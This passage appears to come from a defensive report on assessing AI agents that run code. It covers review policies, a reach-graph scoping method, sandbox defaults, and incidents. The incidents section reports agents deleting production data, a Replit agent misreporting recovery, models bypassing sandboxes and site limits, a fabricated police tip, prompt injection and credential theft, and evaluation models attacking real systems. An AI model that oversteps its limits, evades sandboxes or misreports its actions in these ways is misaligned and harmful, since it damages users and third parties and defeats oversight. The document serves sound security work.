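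Anybody deploying an AI system at Stanford first checks whether it handles administrative data, such as student or financial records, or any other data that the university classes as high-risk, including protected health information. If it does, the deployer fills in a self-service checklist and classifies the system by risk and by audience: one person, Stanford staff and students, or people outside the university. Systems of low or moderate risk can go live immediately. High-risk systems, and those from outside suppliers that Stanford has not approved, need a Data Risk Assessment by the university's privacy and information security offices. Stanford chose this process to avoid a bottleneck, and it seems a sensible way to save reviewers' time for the systems that need it.

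Tool access and autonomy count towards the risk classification, so a shell should affect it. But the deployer considers them only after finding that the data puts the system in scope. For the agent that analyses public weather data, the process ends at that first step, so the deployer never considers its tool access or autonomy. Stanford University also describes the possible damage from an agent serving one person as "bounded to the individual". That is reasonable for an assistant that drafts someone's emails, but wrong for an agent with a shell if the person's account can change shared folders, because the agent works under that account.

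Stanford University covers code execution in its best-practice advice instead. It recommends running code in sandboxes, applying standard security checks to code that agents write, and requiring a review before any agent deploys software to production. These are good safeguards, but a deployer has to know that the advice applies.

The University of Arizona takes the opposite approach and starts from what an agent can do. Its policy binds users of its high-performance computing systems. An assistant may suggest or edit code under supervision. An agent may not execute system commands unless the user has explicitly approved the actions, and nobody may leave an agent in unattended control of commands, files or network activity. Agents also may not start other agents by themselves. Staff may stop an agent that appears likely to endanger the system or other users. The university adds that an agent's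 behaviour can be hard to reconstruct after an incident, which is a good reason to involve a person beforehand.

This rule is easy to apply, and it covers the weather agent without anyone having to classify the data. However, it leads to per-command approval rather than an assessment. Nobody has to establish what the account can reach before the researcher starts approving commands, and the protection depends on the researcher reading each one carefully. The policy also makes no exception for sandboxed agents, so a researcher who has properly isolated an agent must still approve each command.

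MSD, a pharmaceutical company whose practice IMDA describes, links an agent's powers to an impact assessment. It sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors that include the scope of their actions and permissions, the data they can use and the degree of human oversight. Agents at the lower levels go through a light process, and those in the middle go through the company's established AI impact assessment. At higher levels, specialists in the company's overall IT design also review the agent, with testing where appropriate. MSD's levels are not specific to code execution, so the assessment an agent receives depends heavily on whether the person classifying it recognises how far a shell extends its permissions.

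Arizona therefore has a clear trigger, but it doesn't lead to an assessment. MSD does have an assessment, though its trigger is less specific. GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework organises risks by what an agent can do, but it is mainly a method for rating those risks once a review has begun. An organisation that wants code execution to trigger an assessment will have to combine these elements itself.

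### A separate sign-off within the normal review

The Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their established cyber security frameworks and not as a standalone discipline, which is a reason not to run a separate assessment. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. Existing frameworks already include principles such as least privilege, monitoring and incident response, and a single framework keeps governance consistent.

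The agencies are right that a parallel process is dangerous. If an AI committee approves the agent while the security team approves the server, each may assume that the other has checked the agent's credentials. The server team may later add a password without telling the committee. Two registers of systems will also stop matching over time.

But in a normal review, reviewers find only what their questions cover. A standard form covers what a program does and which accounts it uses, on the assumption that the program will stay much the same until the next release. That assumption does not hold for an agent with an interpreter. The agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always carry over to autonomous agents, and that the relevant standards are immature. Adding questions to the existing process is compatible with their advice.

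A separate assessment can therefore be an extra set of questions with its own signature within the normal review. The existing form for new systems would ask whether any part of the system can run code that a model has written or chosen. Asking only whether the system has a code interpreter would miss a database tool that accepts any query, or an agent that can write to a file which the computer later runs. If the answer is yes, the form would open an extra page. Stanford already uses this design for a different purpose. Its deployers complete a common checklist and then an addendum for their category of agent.

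Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, advice for heads of security from a company that sells agents, offers some questions for such a page. It suggests asking what actions the agent can take and under whose identity, and it names code execution and network egress as separate capabilities that widen the range of actions. It also suggests asking how far damage could extend, from one file to the whole organisation, and whether the security team can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. These questions would fit into almost any existing security review, but an impact assessment would also need questions about harm that occurs without an attacker.

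The extra signature also lets an organisation approve an agent but refuse it code execution. The sales-analysis agent, for example, could start with a set of fixed reports while its owners replace the developer's service account and close the open internet connection. If one signature covered the whole system, the approver would have to either hold back the reports as well or accept the proposal as it stood.

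### What reopens an assessment

A capability approval depends on facts that can change after somebody signs it. Five kinds of change matter most for an agent that runs code.

| Change | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **A new model** | How the agent uses the access it already has | The old model stopped when a command failed, and the new one tries other routes |
| **A wider network list** | Where code can send data, and what outside text it can read | Staff allow a code-sharing site for downloads, and the agent can now upload to it too |
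| **New credentials** | Every system the credentials open | An engineer stores a database password on the machine for an unrelated job |
| **New data** | The harm from a leak or a wrong answer | Somebody adds customer addresses to a folder of public prices |
| **An incident or near miss** | The assumptions behind the earlier ratings | A log shows that the sandbox blocked a connection nobody can explain |

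Under Stanford University's framework, a system in scope returns to review if it gains access to new data, new tool calls or write permission, or if its model changes materially. It also returns to review if it gets a wider audience, a new use or a new legal jurisdiction, or if an incident or near miss reveals a previously unknown risk. The framework also requires reclassification whenever an agent's privileges expand, which should cover new credentials.

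An addition to the list of network destinations an agent may reach is easier to overlook. Neither Stanford nor IMDA names it as a trigger, and an administrator can make the change with one line in a settings file, perhaps without adding a tool, password or data. The change may have little effect on an agent with fixed tools, but it gives an agent that runs code another place to send anything the code can read. An organisation should therefore list this change explicitly as a trigger.

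IMDA suggests a lighter process for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full governance review for material ones, such as a new model or a change in autonomy. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment. By this standard, giving an agent code execution for the first time is at least a material change. Adding one well-understood website to the network list might only require answering the network questions again, provided somebody checks whether the site accepts uploads.

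The organisation also has to find out that something has changed. It will know when its own staff add a credential, but a supplier may replace a model or add a code interpreter to a product the organisation has used for years. Stanford's scope includes AI features added to licensed software after purchase. According to IMDA, the PwC Singapore team that built a report-drafting agent also monitors changes to the underlying model and handles them through the firm's standard change process, so that users don't have to notice them.

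Some risks grow without any change to the agent. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, an organisation uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and deal with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's permissions, which allow the attacker to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because every action appears under the trusted agent's identity.

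A better review at launch would have reduced the damage, since the procurement agent's access was too broad from the first day. But it could not have accounted for agents that only later came to depend on this one. A list of changes to the procurement agent might not have prompted another review either, because other agents' growing reliance on it was not a change to the agent itself. The agencies recommend checking authorisation again for each request, so that a permission granted at start-up does not stay valid by default. This check can stop an action that the current rules forbid, but it will let a fraudulent payment through if the rules still allow the agent to approve payments.

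Somebody has to review the rules from time to time. Stanford requires a quarterly access review for agents that serve a department or the public, but not for those that serve one person. For an agent that runs code, an organisation can set an expiry date on the capability approval and have the reviewer check at each renewal which other systems and agents now depend on the agent.

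## Scope: finding out what the code can reach

An assessor has to find out what an agent's code can reach before rating its risks. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends tracing every credential, network route, connected folder and helper service to the resources it can affect. The assessor has to ask about these directly, work out how they connect, and record the limits of the approval.

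### Nine questions

The questions start with what can influence the agent, move on to what the agent can affect, and end with scale.

1. Who or what can start a run? A person typing a request is the obvious answer, but a timer, an incoming email or another program may also start one. If a customer's email starts a run, the public can set the agent to work, even if only staff see the results.
2. Whose content does the agent read? The assessor traces each source back to everyone who can write to it. A colleague's file may contain text from a supplier, who could use it for prompt injection.
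3. Which interpreters and packages may the agent use? A package is ready-made code that a program can load. "Python only" is rarely a real limit, because Python can start other programs. Packages that the agent downloads during a run bring in strangers' code, whereas staff can check a fixed set before installing it.
4. Which account does the code run as? Codex runs with a real user's permissions by default, according to Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, and the sandbox then narrows them. If several programs share an account, the agent also gets whatever permissions the other programs needed.
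5. Which files can the code read, and which can it write? These need separate answers. Read-only access prevents changes but not disclosure, since Jarmak points out that anything the account can read may also leave through the model's output.
6. Which addresses can the code contact? Machines inside the organisation count as well as the internet. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.
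7. What survives after the run? Files, scheduled jobs and database changes all can. GitLab, a company whose software-development platform includes agents, removes the environment in which an automated task ran once the task is complete. Any change that the agent has already submitted to a project remains.
8. What other systems later execute the output? Someone may run a script the agent wrote, but a settings file or a spreadsheet can also contain commands. GitLab warns that one of its configuration files, which sets commands for automated tasks, affects more people than the user who changes it.
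9. How many runs and users are there? At 1,000 runs a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs will appear about every ten days. With many users, the assessor also has to ask whether one person's run can open files left by another's.

What code can reach can differ between phases of a single run. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex has a setup phase with network access and any secrets the user has configured. The service removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then runs offline unless the user enables internet access. An assessor who looked only at the setup phase would overstate what the agent can reach, but skipping that phase would miss what the setup commands can do.

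The answers to the nine questions can also differ between modes of one product, so the assessor should answer them for each mode that staff will be able to select. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* compares the company's modes by their exposure to untrusted data, their write access and their network access. Some modes rely on a sandbox and restricted tools, while others rely mainly on human approval.

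### Drawing the answers as a graph

A dangerous path often runs through several answers, so it helps to put them on one diagram. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Here the nodes are accounts, files, services and programs. An edge from A to B means that A can read B, change B or cause B to run. If *s* is the process that runs the agent's code, then

Reach(*s*) = all nodes *v* such that a chain of edges leads from *s* to *v*.

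Researchers already use similar definitions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, describes work that measures the impact of an action as the set of resources a subject can access within a permission graph.

To build the graph, the assessor writes down the starting process and everything it can read, change or cause to run. The assessor then does the same for each new node, and stops when a full round adds no new nodes.

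Some nodes, such as a file of public prices, give the code no further access. But if a file contains a password, the code can log in with it, so the assessor adds edges from the starting process to everything that password opens. If the code can change a program's file, it can reach whatever that program can reach the next time the program runs.

Jarmak recounts a practitioner's report that in spring 2026 an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds. The practitioner could not recover the backups because the same credentials opened both the database and the backup store. An ordinary system diagram would show the database and its backup as two separate boxes, but a reach graph would show the same credentials leading to both, and an assessor could have seen this before the agent ran anything.

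Removing the direct edge to the backups might not have been enough. Jarmak lists indirect routes to the same result, such as taking on a backup administrator's role, editing the access rules, or using an unrestricted helper service to delete the files. The assessor has to follow these routes too.

The graph should also include the people and systems that can influence the agent. If a supplier can write a file that the agent reads, a path runs from the supplier through the agent to everything the agent can reach. Tracing edges backwards from the customer database therefore shows who might be able to reach it through the agent.

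This method doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent's programs will do, so it avoids the problem that Rice's theorem poses for program checkers. A computer can quickly find every connected node, even in a very large graph, but learning which edges exist is difficult.

### Why an allowed service adds to the reach

If a sandbox blocks every network address except that of one internal service, the graph needs an edge to that service and edges from it to everything the service can reach.

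Computer scientists distinguish permission from authority. In a mailing-list exchange among Nicol, Karp and Miller (2026), Alan Karp gives the example of a service that updates a database when someone calls it. A caller with permission only to call the service still has the authority to make the update. An assessor who lists only the caller's permissions would miss the database.

That example assumes the service works as intended, but a flawed service may do much more. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that the environment's network access extended only to an internal service for installing software packages. That service could connect to the internet, and the models exploited flaws in it to use its connection. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

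GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that an agent that can take over a destination on its allowlist can also reach whatever that destination can reach. GitLab advises organisations to treat an internal service as internet-facing if untrusted code can contact it, and to limit the service's own outbound connections. For example, a package service should be able to contact only the package registries it serves. This limits what the agent can reach through the service while still allowing it to install packages.

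InfoQ (2026) adds that conventional software also carries this risk, but that the risk is greater with an agent because it can reason about how to exploit a service. More flaws therefore matter as models improve, even if nobody changes the sandbox.

A reasonable objection to following every edge is that in a large organisation almost everything connects to everything else. Most programs contact a central login service, which can affect every account. If a graph treated each service as fully open to its callers, almost any agent would appear able to reach the whole company, and the approver would learn very little from the graph.

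The objection is right about graphs that show only who has access to what. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro criticised security analyses that considered only the arrangement of the access graph. They argued that this had led people to "prove" that some systems could not enforce basic policies that they could in fact enforce. A service can limit what it passes on. For example, a login service that only answers "yes" or "no" doesn't give its callers control of every account. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) defines several bounds on permission and authority, some of which depend on how programs behave as well as how they are connected.

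A practical compromise is to draw solid edges for what a service does for its callers when it works properly, and dashed edges for what it could do if someone took it over. The solid edges show how far an ordinary mistake by the agent could reach, and the dashed edges show how much depends on the service having no serious flaw. An approver may accept a long dashed edge from a login service with a dedicated security team, but the same edge from an old, unmaintained package server deserves much more attention.

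### The default limits in Codex

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains how the company chose the default limits for commands that Codex runs on a user's computer. When the user opens a software project, its folder becomes the workspace. By default, commands can write in the workspace and read across most of the machine, but they can't access the network.

OpenAI allows writes in the workspace so that Codex can edit source code without asking permission for every change. A few folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including those that hold Codex's settings and the hooks that Git, the version-control program, runs automatically. If Codex could edit those files directly, it could loosen its own limits or arrange for a command to run later.

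Read access is broad because compilers and other development tools need files outside the project, and limiting it to the workspace would break many ordinary tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that this may leave sensitive files elsewhere on the machine readable, including settings files with access keys.

Blocking the network prevents commands from uploading anything they have read. It also stops them from downloading packages that a project needs, so users who want those downloads have to grant more access.

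The broad reads are much easier to accept because the network is off. A readable access key does limited harm if the code can't send it anywhere or use it to log in to an outside service. Once a user allows network access, every readable secret becomes a greater risk. An assessor should review the read permissions whenever somebody widens the network list, even if the permissions themselves haven't changed.

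Some data leaves the machine even with the network off. The Codex model runs in the cloud, as Wiesen notes, and the software around it adds the output of each command to the prompt. If a command prints the contents of a settings file, that text goes to the model's provider. The sandbox doesn't block this path, because the software that contacts the model runs outside it. The provider therefore belongs on the graph. Whether sending it this data matters depends on the contract with the provider and on how sensitive the files are.

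OpenAI also describes a gap in the default profile. Codex can alter a file in the workspace that one of the user's other programs later runs. That program is outside the sandbox, so the altered code runs with the user's ordinary permissions, which may include full network access. On the graph, this is a path of two edges. The agent's process can change the file, and the user's program can run it.

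OpenAI responds that the sandbox is one layer of defence, and that training helps the model use its access as the user intends. Training may well make such a change less likely, but it doesn't remove either edge from the graph, so the assessor should keep the path and account for the training when rating how likely the harm is.

According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the technical documentation for these profiles, the default profile also allows writes to the system's temporary folders, which other programs may use. OpenAI advises users to treat writes to scripts, build steps, start-up files and shared folders as sensitive. *Permissions* also describes a stricter profile that denies reads outside the workspace, apart from a minimal set of system files. An organisation worried about readable secrets can use this profile instead of the default, though it should expect some tools to stop working.

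### Mapping the sales-analysis agent

The sales-analysis agent answers questions from 200 finance staff, such as why sales fell in one region in March. For each question it writes and runs a Python program on the nightly copy of 40,000 customer records, sometimes adding data from an uploaded file such as a supplier's price list. As first proposed, it has a developer's own service account and open internet access.

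Suppose the assessor asks what else the account is for and learns that the developer uses it to maintain the script that makes the nightly copy. A scheduled job runs this script under a separate login that can read the live database.

The graph now contains a path that is missing from the proposal. The agent's code can change the copying script, the scheduled job runs the script, and the job can read the live database. With open internet access, the altered script could send live customer data anywhere, even hours after the agent's run had finished. The agent never needs a password for the live database.

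In a shorter path, a supplier hides instructions in a price list, a member of staff uploads it, and the agent's code reads the 40,000 records and sends them to the supplier. Some other harms don't require an attacker. The agent might overwrite the copy while cleaning up dates, which would give all 200 staff wrong answers until the next night.

In the developer's second proposal, the code runs under a new account that can only read the nightly copy, the copy no longer contains customer names, and the sandbox blocks all outbound network traffic.

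| What the code can reach | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Nightly copy** | Can read and change it, with names | Can read it, without names |
| **Copying script** | Can change it | No connection |
| **Live database** | Can read it through the copying job | No connection |
| **Internet** | Can contact any address | No connection |
| **Files that staff upload** | Can read them | Can read them |
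| **Results that staff open** | Can write them | Can write them |
| **Model provider** | Receives what the code prints | Receives what the code prints |

The new account removes the most edges because it gives access to only one thing. The agent can no longer change the copy or reach the live database through the script. Making the developer's old account read-only would also have protected the script, but the agent could still have read everything else the developer had access to.

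Removing the names makes the data at the end of an edge less harmful, but it leaves every edge in place and protects the data less than it may appear to. If the copy still has customer numbers and somebody uploads a spreadsheet that lists names beside those numbers, a short program can join the two. The agent may do this just to answer a staff member's request for a list of the ten largest customers.

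"No egress" also needs checking, because if the nightly copy sits on a database server, the code has to send traffic out of the sandbox to reach it. The server would then be an allowed service with its own connections. The second proposal can avoid this by placing the copy inside the sandbox as a read-only file each night.

The last three rows of the table do not change. A price list with hidden instructions can no longer cause a mass upload, but it can still lead the agent to report the wrong figures. Results go to staff laptops, and a spreadsheet can contain formulas or small programs that run when someone opens it. The laptop is outside the sandbox and has internet access, which is the same kind of gap that OpenAI describes for Codex. The company could close most of this gap by letting the agent return only images and plain text, though this would somewhat inconvenience staff who want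 to work with the numbers.

Uploaded files may also be exposed to other users. If all 200 staff share one workspace, code run for a junior analyst might be able to read a salary file that a manager uploaded the day before. Giving each run its own workspace and deleting it afterwards would prevent this.

In Jarmak's account of a year of agent deployments inside one organisation, overly narrow permissions left agents making decisions from incomplete information. Jarmak suggests deciding read and write access separately, so that an agent can see what it needs without being able to change it. The second proposal does this, and it should serve for most questions about sales. It would fail if staff regularly needed same-day figures, in which case someone would have to justify a connection to the live database.

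### What the scope statement should exclude

The scope statement turns the map into the limits of the capability approval. People usually write down what the agent may use. They should also record what it must not be able to reach, because nobody can check a limit that exists only by omission. For the sales-analysis agent, a short statement might read:

> The agent may run Python for finance staff in the sandbox. Its code may read the nightly copy of the database, which omits names, and files the current user has uploaded. It must not be able to reach the live database, the copying script, other users' files or any network address. The sandbox deletes all working files after each run. This approval does not cover connections to email or shared drives, or spreadsheets with macros.

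Engineers can test the third-to-last sentence of that statement by running a program that tries to open the live database and confirming that it fails. The final sentence lists things that nobody has assessed, so if the finance team later asks for an email connection, they can see that the existing approval doesn't cover it.

A scope statement can easily omit the parts of a product that its sandbox or permission settings don't cover. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's file tools, hooks and connections to outside tool servers run outside it, so "Claude Code runs in a sandbox" is an incomplete description. OpenAI likewise notes that Codex's permission profiles do not govern app connectors, browser use or commands that a user has approved to run with wider access. A scope statement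 for either product has to list which of these the organisation has switched off and which it has assessed separately.

### Where mapping fails

A map can be wrong because the assessor doesn't know about a credential. Developers leave passwords in old scripts and settings files, and nobody keeps a list. New credentials can also appear during a run. Goel gives the example of a build pipeline that fails and writes access keys into its error log, which the agent may then read. The assessor can search the files the agent's account can open, but the search won't find a key that a program prints later. Narrow read access protects better because it also covers secrets nobody has found.

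An account can also inherit permissions from a group it belongs to, or from a group that contains that group, so its own settings page may show almost none of what it can open. An administrator who gives the group access to a payroll folder also gives the agent access, probably without knowing that the agent exists. It is therefore safer to test what the account can open than to rely on its list of granted permissions. It is also safer to give the agent an account that belongs to no shared groups.

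The settings may also describe limits that are not enforced. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the software lacks the privileges to create the sandbox, it prints a warning and runs the command without one. An assessor who relied on the settings file would then list addresses and folders as blocked even though the code could reach them. By contrast, OpenAI says that Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the system cannot enforce the chosen limits.

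Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, are harder still because they may not exist when the assessor draws the map. A sub-agent might run under another account, use other tools or start further agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026) contains a researchers' proposal to guarantee that a sub-agent's reach never exceeds that of the agent that started it. The system gives every resource *r* a score, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1 for how much damage it could contribute. Each agent has a scope and a damage budget, and the system deducts from the budget before every action. For the agent at position *i* in the chain, the largest possible reach is

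BR(*i*) = the resources in its scope whose blast(*r*) is no more than its remaining budget.

A sub-agent's scope can only be narrower than its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the sub-agent's limit. If the parent has a ceiling of 0.6 and has used 0.2, the sub-agent can touch only resources that score 0.4 or less. After an action that uses another 0.3, that limit falls to 0.1. BR(*i*) therefore always lies within BR(*i* − 1), so an attacker who takes over a sub-agent can reach no more than the parent could at that point.

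The proof is sound for resources that the system tracks and controls. It does not cover a forgotten password, because the system has no score for whatever the password opens and may not detect the login at all. The proof also requires infrastructure that passes scopes and budgets down the chain, which an ordinary shell does not do. Without that infrastructure, the assessor should either rule out sub-agents in the scope statement or treat each one as another starting process and add everything it can reach to the map.

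## How code execution goes wrong

A map of reach shows what an agent's code could damage, but not how the damage might come about. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, the paper that introduced GovTech's risk framework, name three failure modes:

- **Agent failure.** The agent itself performs badly, behaves unreliably or pursues something its owners did not intend.
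- **Outside manipulation.** Somebody with bad intentions causes or tricks the agent to depart from its intended behaviour.
- **A broken tool or environment.** Something the agent depends on fails, falls into an attacker's hands or was never adequate.

Real incidents often combine two of these. Several of the best-documented ones began with a broken environment and became serious because of what the agent did next.

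### Plain errors

In December 2025, according to the Japanese technology site @IT, a user asked Claude Code to tidy up the packages in an old software project, and the agent ran a delete command that covered the user's entire home directory. The user reported permanently losing data, including the Mac's saved passwords. Claude Code had the same file permissions as the person who started it, so a command meant for one folder could also delete files in the others. An assessor who asked which files the code could write to would have found that it could write to all of the user's files. The assessor would then need to ask whether there was a backup that the same account could not delete.

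The case comes from Docker's May 2026 list of serious agent incidents between October 2024 and February 2026. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has a commercial interest in stories about agents that ran without isolation.

In a second case on the list, from December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) used Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to fix a minor bug in Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Kiro had the same permissions as an operator. According to @IT, Kiro judged that the best course was to delete the production environment (the live system that customers use) and rebuild it from scratch. Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours in one of AWS's Chinese regions.

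After the Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, Amazon blamed user error, not AI. The company said the engineer's role had misconfigured access permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with commands typed by hand.

Amazon is right that the deletion required permissions the engineer should not have had. Its explanation is less convincing about how likely the deletion was, since few engineers would delete a production system to fix a minor bug. Either explanation leads an assessor to ask what the agent's account can do besides the task. Here it could delete a live service, and somebody could have established that before Kiro ran.

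The best-known case occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with an agent from Replit, a company that provides an online programming environment. The agent could change the production database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and told the agent 11 times in plain language not to change anything. It erased the database anyway, destroying more than 1,200 records. According to @IT, the agent had reasoned that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix.

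Lemkin discovered the loss himself and described it publicly. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but Replit's rollback function worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from production ones.

The freeze existed only as text in the agent's prompt. If an assessor had asked what would stop the code from writing to the live database during a freeze, the only safeguard to report would have been Lemkin's instruction. The false statement about recovery shows that somebody who relies on the agent's own report of the damage may give up on data that still exists. An organisation should therefore know beforehand how it would restore each system and who would do it.

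### Overreach

The Replit agent acted against an instruction, but no technical barrier blocked it. In cases of overreach, an agent runs into a restriction and finds a way around it to finish its task. A useful test for overreach is whether the harm would still have occurred if the agent had stopped at the first refusal or error. The home directory would still have been deleted, because the delete command ran without either.

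In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which collects cases of both kinds. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, with Claude working around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. The model looked for another way to get its answer, found a flaw in the university's server, used it to run commands there, and then completed the calculations.

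Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, used free link-shortening services to get around a length limit on some of Anthropic's tools for fetching web pages. The limit was there to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks, so bypassing it weakened a safeguard, although no attacker was involved. In two further cases, Mythos 5 used access tokens that public websites give to every visitor's browser to query data that the public would normally have to pay for. It is more debatable whether this broke a rule, since the sites gave out the tokens freely, but the model still bypassed the route the owners provided.

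Other cases in the same collection were plain errors. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

The case that drew the most attention also involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide. On 18 July 2026, the model sent the Philadelphia police a tip whose writer claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing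 sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

The police department says its systems marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. It also says that Anthropic discovered the tip only on 28 September, and calls the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, by Ghaffary, quotes the White House's much harsher description of "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

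These agents did not always write a program to take these actions, but any agent with code execution and open egress could take all of them. It is a mistake to record "can browse the web" as read access, because a connection that can fetch a page can usually also submit the form on it. Asking which outside systems the agent could change, including those that accept messages from anyone, would have exposed the risk in the Philadelphia case. After these discoveries, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

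Overreach can also harm people who have nothing to do with the organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) highlighted a case that ABC News reported in August. An AI assistant made unapproved changes to a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The directorate calls such behaviour specification gaming, which occurs when an agent achieves the stated objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted.

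Long tasks probably increase the danger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw failures that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended access, then restored limited access after adding safeguards. In an example from Benzinga's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*, staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it found a weakness in its sandbox and submitted a proposed change to a public software project instead.

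A more capable model should make fewer plain errors, but it may also be better at finding a way around a barrier. An assessor therefore cannot assume that switching to a newer model lowers every risk. To assess overreach, the assessor should ask what the agent can still try when it cannot complete the task within its limits. Repeated attempts in a log to get around a barrier are a warning even if they all failed.

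### From outside content to running code

A prompt injection works in much the same way whether the hidden text arrives in an email, a web page or a comment on a software project. The model mistakes the text for a request and writes a command, which runs with the permissions of the agent's account.

@IT describes a report by the security company Kaspersky on an agent built with OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents. The agent read an email containing hidden instructions and sent an outsider a private key, a secret file that proves its owner's identity to other systems. In a researcher's demonstration, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a user asked Claude to summarise a document that then led the agent's code to send the user's private data to an attacker.

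The scope question about whose content the agent reads would have exposed the danger in both cases.

An outsider can also supply code directly. Many agents accept extensions, often called skills, which run with the same permissions as the agent. @IT reports that in a campaign known as ClawHavoc, attackers used misleading descriptions to distribute hundreds of malicious skills that installed software for stealing login details. The attack did not require a model to misread anything, because users installed the malicious code themselves, and the agent's permissions made that code more useful to the attacker.

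The compromise of Nx in August 2025 combined both methods in an unusual order. Attackers published malicious versions of the packages for Nx, a tool that developers use to manage large software projects. Installing these packages ran the attackers' code on the developer's machine. That code looked for AI agents installed there and instructed them to search for credentials, including access tokens for GitHub, the code-sharing site, and keys for logging in to other computers. It then posted what was found in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts.

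In prompt injection, text leads an agent to run code, but in the Nx attack, malicious code was already running and used the agents to do part of its work. The attackers could have written their own search program, which malware often includes. However, an agent can search from a general description of what to look for, and the developer has already allowed it to read files. It may also attract less suspicion, since coding agents routinely read through a project's files.

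A review that treated the agent as the only source of danger would have missed this. The review should cover who or what can start a run, which on an ordinary laptop includes any program running under the developer's account. An organisation might well conclude that the agent should need a separate login or be blocked from reading the folders where developers keep their keys. The agent in this case added to an existing break-in but did not cause it, so removing the agent would have reduced the harm without preventing the attack.

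### Test environments that were open to the internet

The fullest public record of a broken environment comes from Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. In these tests, a Claude model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the environments, knew about it. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic applies to its released products.

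Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which models gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic considers the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 the most serious. In the exercise, the model found credentials that gave it access to the real internet. A document in the scenario indicated that its fictional target would install a package with a particular name, so the model set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. It spent most of the session trying to register an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged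 to security companies that scan new packages. One company's scanner exposed its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

In four runs of one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task.

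Nobody noticed these incidents when they happened. Anthropic found three of them in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not detected the activity. The January incident was not found until August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further case of similar severity.

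In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the prompts contained false information. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, showing both biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (being willing to risk harm to complete the task).

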